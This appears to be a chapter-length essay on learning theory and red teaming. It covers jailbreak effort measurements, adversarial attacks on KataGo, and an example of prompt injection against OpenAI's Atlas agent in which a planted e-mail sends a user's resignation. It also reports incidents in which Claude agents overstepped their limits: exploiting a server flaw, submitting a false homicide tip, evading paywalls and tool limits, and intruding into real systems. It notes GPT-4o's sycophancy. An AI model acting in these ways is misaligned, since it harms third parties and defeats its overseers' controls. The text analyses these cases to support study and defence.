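The follow-up paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defends local generalization with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable representation of the images would place the two far apart. The learner needs to know only the distance to the nearest stored input, not the representation or L. But that distance has to reflect danger, and someone looking for faults has good reason to search for inputs that look familiar but need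 a different answer.

The mentor matters just as much, because regret measures only how far the learner falls short of the mentor. If the mentor would survive the game with probability 60%, a learner with no regret does no better. The mentor must also be available whenever the learner asks, which is at least 100,000 times in the one-feature example.

The safety guarantee in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) similarly depends on mentors never causing a specified kind of catastrophic event. The agent hands control to a mentor as soon as such an event first occurs. It also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it loses some harmless actions.

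### Lasting consequences, and no mentor at all

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that must earn rewards as well as survive, in a world where an action can affect every later situation and some changes are permanent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If it instead compared them from each situation the agent reached, a robot stuck in a ditch would count as a success, since no action could improve its position.

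Under assumptions like those of the first paper, the agent's shortfall in total reward and its number of queries both grow more slowly than T, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. For avoiding catastrophe with one feature, the same paper gives a loss of survival that falls more slowly, as T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/3), up to logarithms, but the number of queries grows only as T^(3/4), about 31,600 in a million rounds.

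*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, so the learner can only act or abstain. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and the learner knows one input where acting is beneficial.

If very distant inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If all T inputs lie at distance T from the familiar point, no learner, however cautious, can guarantee an average regret that goes to zero. Acting once to find out what happens could lose about LT, while never acting could forgo a reward of T.

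When the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's learner achieves vanishing average regret. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar point, and only where past results do not show that acting is harmful. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is most useful when there are few.

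## Red teams, human and automated

A red team searches for inputs that make an AI system fail, so that its developers can repair the system before anyone exploits the failures. The testers may be employees, contractors, outside experts or other AI models. If each new failure takes more effort to find as repairs accumulate, that suggests the team is searching at random, while steady effort suggests a targeted search. Either pattern can also result from a change of testers or from narrow repairs.

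It also matters whether the team can see the current version of the system and react to it. A team that works through a fixed list of attacks is an oblivious adversary. A system can learn to withstand every attack on the list and still fail against one designed for that system.

### Minutes per failure before and after training

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continued short stories and a classifier that had to block every continuation in which a character gets hurt. A failure was any such continuation that the classifier let through. For this study, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, timed human testers before and after a repair to the classifier.

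Redwood attacked and retrained the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples by hand that the classifier got wrong, a language model then paraphrased them, and in the last round the contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes. The rounds contributed about 19,000 new examples, a third of them injurious, to a training set of 166,210. The contractors saw the classifier's score for every draft, so they could react to the version they were attacking.

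| Average minutes per failure (95% interval) | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Retraining made failures harder to find. Fatigue and practice are unlikely to explain the difference, because in the main comparison Redwood randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without revealing which one it was. The gain was small compared with the threshold game, where a single counterexample doubles the guaranteed minimum number of random tries. Redwood used about 19,000 examples to double the time it took to find a failure once.

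The contractors were also much better than random searchers. Among 100,033 ordinary story snippets, the original classifier let through two injurious ones, or about one in 50,000. If a contractor tries a new wording every 12 seconds, they can make 100 tries in 20 minutes. One success in 100 tries is 500 times the random rate. With ordinary stories as the base measure, a σ-smooth adversary can succeed that often only if σ is at most 0.002.

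The retrained classifier also let through two snippets, so there is no sign that random failures became rarer, though the counts are too small to rule out a halving of the rate. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* is more pessimistic than the original paper. The team had hoped for a classifier that never failed, as far as they could tell. After publication, one member took about 40 minutes to construct a failure that included a graphic death.

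Most of the failures the contractors themselves found were borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded a low score rather than a severe injury. The average time to find a failure can therefore rise while the worst failures can still be found. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, and many contractors kept using the same simple tactics.

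### Twenty rounds with an unrepaired copy

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran many more rounds and kept an unrepaired copy of their model for comparison. The model had to judge whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Crowd workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs and earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model, if other workers confirmed the label.

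One group of workers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, which took about a day. A second group faced the original model throughout, and a third wrote statements without any model. Each group produced 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. The first two groups saw the model's answer after each statement, so they could adapt to it.

The share of statements that fooled the retrained model fell over the rounds, while the share that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant. All three groups worked in parallel at the same times of day, so the retraining is the likely cause. Fooling the retrained model probably became harder than the falling share suggests, because the statements written against it also became grammatically more complex from round to round. Wallace and colleagues estimated that such an example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one.

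For the first four rounds, ordinary training data gave the best accuracy on a test set that experts wrote without using a model. After 20 rounds, a model trained on statements written to fool its own successive versions made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. Even with about 700 training examples per paragraph, it reached only 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

### Expert hours per serious failure

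In recent tests of chatbots with several layers of safeguards, testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a system to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in both systems. The first took 10 minutes of expert time and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

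If both searches had been equally hard on average and their lengths had varied at random, the second would have taken at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one case in 43, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the searches were run on two different systems, not on one system before and after a repair. The 10-minute search also involved finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new method. The comparison shows that the time needed to find a serious failure can rise a great deal, but it doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

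The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports that this took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Better safeguards against biological misuse may therefore make the work take 30 times as long for someone who wants help with a biological weapon, but they don't slow down a tester who will accept any failure, because that tester can choose the easiest category.

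More capable models have not automatically been harder to break. The institute found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the systems in a public attack competition. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

The figures from 2026 do not show expert hours rising much further. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that Davies and his team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) reports that the institute's experts found one jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. These tests covered different systems and categories from the seven-hour test, so the results do not form a trend.

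The institute's testers often see more than an ordinary attacker can. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological risks, model variants without some of the usual guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so they could test others separately. The theory's adaptive adversary sees only the learner's past behaviour, while these testers could study parts of its program. An outsider would probably need more hours to find the same failure.

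### Searches that end without a failure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports a much longer search with a different outcome. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working software exploits. It found no universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers obtained an exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.

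An unsuccessful search gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find a failure. If serious failures turned up at random once every 25 hours on average, a 74-hour search would find none about one time in 20. Even 25 hours is more than three times the seven hours in the institute's earlier test, although the tasks and the definition of a failure differ.

Anthropic also runs an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards that plays the part of a human tester. It can call the target up to 400 times per session, see which requests the safeguards blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran this attacker against four of its models, eight times each, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5. Because both versions faced the same attacker, the comparison isn't affected by changes in the testers.

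The security company Gray Swan used an attacker trained on many red-team strategies, including some from its public competitions. Out of 100 harmful questions and 100 that have both harmful and legitimate uses, it obtained useful information on only two, both from the second group.

Refusal rates measure something different from expert hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent try, an attacker would need about 12 tries per success instead of 2.4. But these rates apply to a particular set of tests, and an attacker can look for attacks outside it. The system card for GPT-6 Astra distinguishes regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds, from new rounds with OpenAI's latest automated attackers, and only the new rounds can measure how much effort it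 takes to find the next failure.

Bug bounties extend the search for faults beyond the developer's own testers by paying outsiders to report them. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The company proposes to grade each jailbreak partly by how many different tasks it works on and partly by how easily an attacker could obtain it, which is a rough measure of search effort. A public method gets the full score for ease, while a confidential one that took months of specialist work can get zero.

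The announcement doesn't give the number of reports or the hours spent per report. Even a complete list of reports would leave out the time spent by people who searched and found nothing. A drop in reports could mean that failures are becoming harder to find, or that fewer people are looking.

Developers and testers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The learning games assume that each counterexample comes with its correct label, but in such a dispute someone first has to decide what the label is.

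### Trained attackers in the game of Go

The most detailed record of automated attack and repair comes from the board game Go. The best Go programs play far better than any person, and each game has a clear winner, so the labels are not in dispute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest openly available program, in almost every game. The attacker played Go badly but could steer KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then losing it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited such a weakness.

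Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the ring attack.
- **Repeated attack and repair.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and did this nine times.
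- **A different network.** They built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

After each defence, the researchers trained a new attacker against a frozen copy of the program. The attacker could submit any position to the program's network and see the output, but could not inspect the weights. It could therefore adapt fully to the current version of the program, which could not learn during the attack.

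In the table, "search" is the number of look-ahead steps the program may use before each move. More search makes the program stronger. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computing used to train the program.

| Program under attack | Search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
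| KataGo May 2023, known attacks | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, known attacks | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, new type of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo May 2024, known attacks | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024, known attacks | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
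| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The percentage in the last row is high because the researchers trained the transformer program only briefly. The attacker's additional training against it still used less computation than the program's own training.

Every defence worked against the attack it targeted. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and in the repeated series each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The version after nine rounds also beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But each time, a newly trained attacker learned to win. Most used a variant of the ring attack, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it.

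The paper's totals also show that later attacks took less additional training than the first. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, each a day's work by one V100 graphics processor. Extending its training to beat the KataGo of May 2023 took another 1,155. Starting from that second attacker, the researchers needed 1,098 more for the December 2023 version and 293 for the version of May 2024. Over the same year, KataGo's cumulative training grew from 25,888 to 41,511 GPU-days, most of it ordinary play.

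The effort needed for the next ring attack therefore did not rise over a year of repairs, and it may have fallen. The figures do not establish a downward trend, because the training schedules differed and the attackers' win rates were not equal. But they are evidence that effort does not double here as it does in the threshold game with random search.

The nine-round defence did make attacks require more compute when the program used more search. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at a search of 512, after a total of 1,401 GPU-days. At 4,096 it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. The last attacker in the main series won fairly often even at a search of 65,536, but it took a total of 7,337 GPU-days. Against the original KataGo, an attacker that took less than a third as many GPU-days had won 72% of games at a search of ten million.

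Finding failures also took much more computing than repairing them. In the nine-round series, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that more efficient ways of generating varied attacks might make a full defence possible.

An amateur Go player can defend against the ring attack almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. A simple correct rule therefore exists, but the programs did not learn it from repeated counterexamples. In a version space, each counterexample removes every rule that disagrees with it, while a neural network may change its response only to positions that resemble the example.

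### A developer's loop of attack and repair

OpenAI uses a similar loop to protect the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and e-mails and acts for the user. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop as follows:

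1. A language model, the attacker, proposes a piece of malicious text.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and repeats the simulation several times before it commits to a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success, improves the attacker.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks on which the current one fails.

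In one demonstration, the attacker planted an e-mail that caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After finding a new class of attacks, OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. It says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

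This attacker can adapt more than most outsiders can, because it sees reasoning that OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI hopes this will let it find failures before outsiders do. But the account includes no success rates or measure of the effort each new attack takes, so it doesn't show whether failures are becoming harder to find. It also doesn't include a test against an attacker trained separately from the loop. In Go, a test of that kind exposed weaknesses that the program's record against earlier opponents had not revealed.

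OpenAI does not expect the loop to end, because it considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved. It aims to keep making attacks harder. This is a more modest aim than a mistake bound, since attacks could keep getting harder and still succeed an unlimited number of times.

### How many failures one repair removes

The number of random tries needed to find the next failure depends on how many faults each repair removes. In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated faults, the next failure still takes about 1,010 tries to find after ten repairs. Suppose instead that the faults form 20 families of 50 and each repair removes a whole family. The next failure then takes about 2,000 tries after ten repairs and about 20,000 after 19.

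Redwood's experiment gives some evidence that failures come in families. Training on the handwritten and paraphrased failures made the classifier more resistant to attacks with the editing tool, which it had not yet encountered. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that contractors had used against earlier versions, and the attacks that defeated it worked nearly as well on those versions. So most of the remaining failures were old ones that the training had missed, not new ones that the repairs had introduced.

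In its later account, though, Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the typical signs of its contractors' attacks. Such a repair covers a family of attacks made by the same people with the same tools, which don't necessarily describe the same kind of injury. Those contractors would then need more time to find each failure, but anyone who works differently would not.

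The number of human-written attacks also matters. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes a method that trains a generator on such attacks and uses the generator to produce many more for training. With about 1,000 human examples, the resulting model became more robust to unseen attacks from later rounds, but with fewer than 500 the improvement did not carry over. A developer who repairs a system after each report may therefore see little benefit beyond the reported case until many similar reports have accumulated.

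In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the model improved on new statements about the ten paragraphs it had trained on, including statements that experts wrote without trying to fool it. The improvement did not carry over to two outside test sets, where the model did no better than it had before the first round.

### The case for a smoothed red team

Limited budgets are the simplest reason to expect testers to behave like smoothed adversaries, because a team that can send only so many requests is unlikely to find the rarest failures. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a failure, fewer than 1% of searches with 6,500 independent requests will find it. Once repairs have removed the common failures, searches take longer and usually find nothing, as happened in most of the outside tests of Fable 5.1.

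People mostly write the kinds of sentences that other people write, and Redwood's contractors kept returning to the same tactics. Their attempts therefore form clusters, and a developer can use past attempts to predict what the next ones will probably look like.

The definition of σ-smoothness fits red teaming better if each input stands for a family of similar requests and a repair covers the whole family. It does not fit exact wordings, because a tester can type any sentence with certainty, however improbable it is under the base measure. When inputs are families, the tester is limited by how precisely it can choose one that the developer has not yet repaired.

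Even this version does not guarantee few failures. Nobody can write down the distribution of red-team requests, so the base measure is unknown. The number of failures can then grow with √T instead of log T, even for thresholds.

The base measure would also have to stay fixed when the testers change. OpenAI points out that its automated attacker improves whenever the language model behind it does. The attacker that found a new type of weakness in KataGo started from an early version of the original attacker, because the researchers wanted it to explore. If a new attacker searches where earlier ones almost never did, the earlier attackers' record is little help in predicting how long the new search will take.

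### The case for the worst case

Attackers' budgets look less limited when added together. A thousand teams that each send 6,500 independent requests would have a more than 99% chance of triggering the one-in-a-million failure. Automation makes searches on that scale easier. The Star describes an attack in which Davies's team sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it complied. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

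Only the first attacker has to do the search. Once a method is public, anyone can use it to target a failure precisely, as in the institute's 10-minute test. The smoothness condition limits how much probability an adversary can put on a failure, but it does not protect against an adversary that already knows where the failure is, unless the developer repairs it first.

Adaptive search is the other main reason to plan for the worst case. The Go attackers succeeded because they could test ideas against the current program and learn from the results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated attackers get similar feedback. Even with limited feedback, Redwood's contractors still found failures when they had no editing tool and little more than a changing score to guide them.

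The pure worst case nevertheless exaggerates what these attackers can do. The bisecting adversary finds a failure on every try, while real teams need hours of expert time or hundreds of GPU-days. The Go results more closely resemble an adversary that needs roughly the same effort to find each failure, however many repairs came before. In the model that mixes a few aimed inputs with many random ones, failures likewise accumulate in proportion to the number of rounds.

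The number of failures testers find soon depends heavily on whether the time needed to find each one stays constant or rises. Suppose the first serious failure takes seven expert hours to find. If that time never changes, testers find 142 failures in 1,000 hours, but if it doubles after every repair, they find only seven. Redwood's measurement and the fall in Wallace and colleagues' fooling rate show the effort rising for human testers, though much more slowly than doubling with each repair. The ring attacks on KataGo are closer to the constant case.

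The terms of access can also affect which adversary model better fits a red team. A company that runs a system on its own computers can limit an attacker's useful tries by blocking accounts after suspicious requests and repairing the system during the search. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can search a private copy for as long as they like. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers cannot patch jailbreaks in copies they no longer host, so the sequence of counterexamples and repairs never begins for those copies.

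## Ordinary users after deployment

Most people use an AI system to get things like a summary, a recipe or working code, not to find its faults. They run into a failure only when the system happens to handle such a request badly. If the developer has tested the system on similar requests, failures should be about as rare in use as in testing. How far this holds depends on whether real requests are σ-smooth relative to the test requests.

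If the developer draws test requests from a base measure μ and real requests are σ-smooth relative to μ, failures are at most 1/σ times as common in use as in testing. If 10,000 random test requests produce no failure, the failure rate under μ is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.1, the rate in use is then below 0.3%, which allows about 3,000 failures in a million requests. Because this calculation treats the system as fixed and bounds only the failure rate, the number of failures can keep growing with use. If people send requests that have zero probability under μ, real requests are not σ-smooth for any σ, and the test does not bound the failure rate.

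### Variety and change in real requests

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured how requests to Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot changed between April and September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from people who had apparently started using it in that period, and used a language model to sort them by purpose. They did the same for WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The WildChat figures cover March 2023 to August 2024.

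| Purpose | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Text generation was 1.9 times as common among Copilot requests in late September as in early April, so if a developer had tested Copilot on the early April requests, σ would be at most 0.53. A σ of 0.53 would be harmless, since halving σ adds only one mistake to the bound for thresholds with a known base measure. But the categories are very broad, and dividing them more finely can only lower σ. A single new use can become a hundred times as common while its category hardly changes.

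The two services differ more than either changed over time. A developer who tested on WildChat would have seen almost no requests to find a website, which made up one in 19 Copilot requests at the start. If the WildChat share were 0.05%, σ would be at most about 0.01. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat contains far too many "power users" to represent ordinary conversations. Other collections have similar limits. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a chatbot demonstration and a site for comparing models, and records little about its users. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) records age, education and occupation, but most of its participants use AI often.

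Real requests are nonetheless more varied than the examples that developers have traditionally paid people to write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found WildChat requests more diverse than those in two widely used datasets of rated answers. Even a million conversations provide little information about the rarest requests. If one conversation in a million contains a particular request, a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of missing it, while a service with a billion conversations a day receives it about 1,000 times daily.

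The same paper finds that about 31% of user messages in WildChat retry a request that the model has already answered, and most of these explain what was wrong. After the fifth turn of a conversation, such explained retries make up 83% of user messages. Only 1.25% of all messages are positive feedback. Ordinary users are thus adaptive adversaries in the technical sense, because they react to the model's answers, and their feedback consists mostly of counterexamples.

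### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

A small test can miss a failure even if real requests come from the same distribution, because users send far more requests than the test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Since a language model can answer the same request differently each time, they define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but its probability still helps predict failures.

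The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw m test requests and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

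The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially. If the score follows a straight line, every tenfold increase in requests divides −log p by the same factor.

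For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% reach 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests, it should be 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. We would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 requests fails about 1.7% of the time, even if the test produced no failures.

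Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 requests per topic, and the forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look ready for release.

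The Gumbel method's advantage was larger for a second quantity, the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level. With 1,000 test requests, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the log-normal by about 11,000. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in three out of four cases about whether some request would elicit the information more than half the time.

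Even when no single request is dangerous, many tiny risks can add up, as they do for a learner that must not fail in any round. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### When use and testing differ

All these results assume that test requests and real requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This held in the experiments because both came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses, and they leave both for later work. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, but point out that a trial does not capture changes over time.

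The paper does not calculate how a limited mismatch between test and real requests would affect the forecast, but a bound follows from the definition of smoothness. If real requests are σ-smooth relative to the test distribution, the share of real requests above any level of risk is at most 1/σ times the share of test requests above it. The level that one in n real requests reaches is therefore no higher than the level that one in n/σ test requests reaches. The developer can allow for the mismatch by forecasting for n/σ requests instead of n.

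In the example with 100,000 requests, σ = 0.5 raises the predicted worst case only from 1.7% to 2.7%. With σ = 0.001, the developer must forecast for 100 million requests, and the predicted worst case becomes 30%. That forecast also extends the line five powers of ten beyond the test, while the published experiments extended it by at most three. This correction doesn't work for requests that the test distribution could never have produced.

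### New uses

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A test set drawn from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few of these conversations.

New uses tend to come from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex over time, while the increase across the whole population was about three times as large because later users behaved differently from the first ones. A trial on a perfectly random sample of existing users may therefore still be a poor guide to next year's requests.

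The developer also causes some of the change. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* predicts that people will change what they ask as models become more capable. A system that gets good at tax returns will receive more of them, including complicated ones. The base measure then depends on the learner, and if the learner cannot know it in advance, the number of mistakes can grow with √T even for thresholds. Fresh samples help, and Jones and colleagues propose monitoring elicitation probabilities during use and revising the forecast as requests arrive. However, this monitoring detects a new use only after it has begun, when some people have already encountered failures.

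### Prompts that many people share

Smoothness also fails when a large share of traffic falls on a single input. Hicke and Tomlinson found enormous spikes in the number of conversations in the later WildChat data, caused by prompts that reused one template for jobs such as translation. They excluded data from September 2024 onward to avoid most of these prompts. A template that nobody used during testing can account for 1% of requests a month later. If the base measure covers individual wordings, this rules out any useful σ.

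A prompt shared by many users adds only one mistake in the learning game if the repair holds. Outside the game, the damage depends on how long the repair takes. If 10,000 people a day send the prompt and the developer needs ten days to repair the model, 100,000 people encounter the same failure. When the shared prompt is a translation template, a repair for one text may also leave the next text mistranslated.

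Random answers make it harder to tell whether a repair holds. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 tries on average, a developer who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but a million uses will produce about 1,000 failures. Popular prompts are easy to find in the logs, so the developer can treat them as a known pool and run each one thousands of times.

A company that builds an application on a language model usually places the same instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, so one unfortunate prompt can affect all the application's users. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities. For each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose answers in which it sought power, avoided shutdown or copied itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest such probability were off by 5 percentage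 points on average. When no prompt in the test had made a bad answer more likely than not, the average error was 14 points. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

### A few users who aim

When a share ε of requests comes from people who aim at the remaining faults, every threshold learner makes at least εT/2 mistakes in expectation for some target, however harmless the other requests are. Even a tiny share can include many attackers. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If one in a million were a determined attacker, there would be 500 attackers, more than most companies could hire as a red team.

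Some people misuse these systems on purpose. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) presents case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, though these do not show how common such users are. The company considers AI-written exploits less of a concern than the speed and breadth that AI adds to every stage of a cyberattack. That makes the deliberate minority harder to model, because many stages of an attack involve ordinary work such as research or writing scripts. The same request can be legitimate from one person and harmful from another, and no rule based only on the request can then be right both times. The data are therefore not realizable, and the developer can hope only for low regret.

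### Agents on the open web

A web agent, like the one in OpenAI's Atlas browser, gets only a small part of its input from the user's request. The rest comes from pages and files that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and what the agent does on one page determines which page it sees next.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

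- They used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have.
- They worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and calls the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. It does not name the organizations and leaves out details that could expose weaknesses in their systems.

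Journalists identified one of the sites. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to stop before submitting them.

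Nobody was trying to make the model fail. The pages were selected at random, whereas a bisecting adversary chooses each input to force a mistake. But the web is so varied that a random page can easily be one for which nobody has considered what the agent should do. Feedback was also much slower than in the learning game, where the correction arrives before the next input. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event.

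Rijo reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal tests. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the company does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The cut-off protects outsiders from the tests, but the tests have to use stored or simulated pages while it lasts. These may be less like the pages customers' agents will encounter, which would lower σ.

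Anthropic's earlier investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how much a failure rate depends on the base measure. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, or one in 120 million.

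The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because all the incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the lower rate would be of little use to a customer who runs security exercises all day.

### A failure that ordinary requests revealed

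On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports from users before the reversal.

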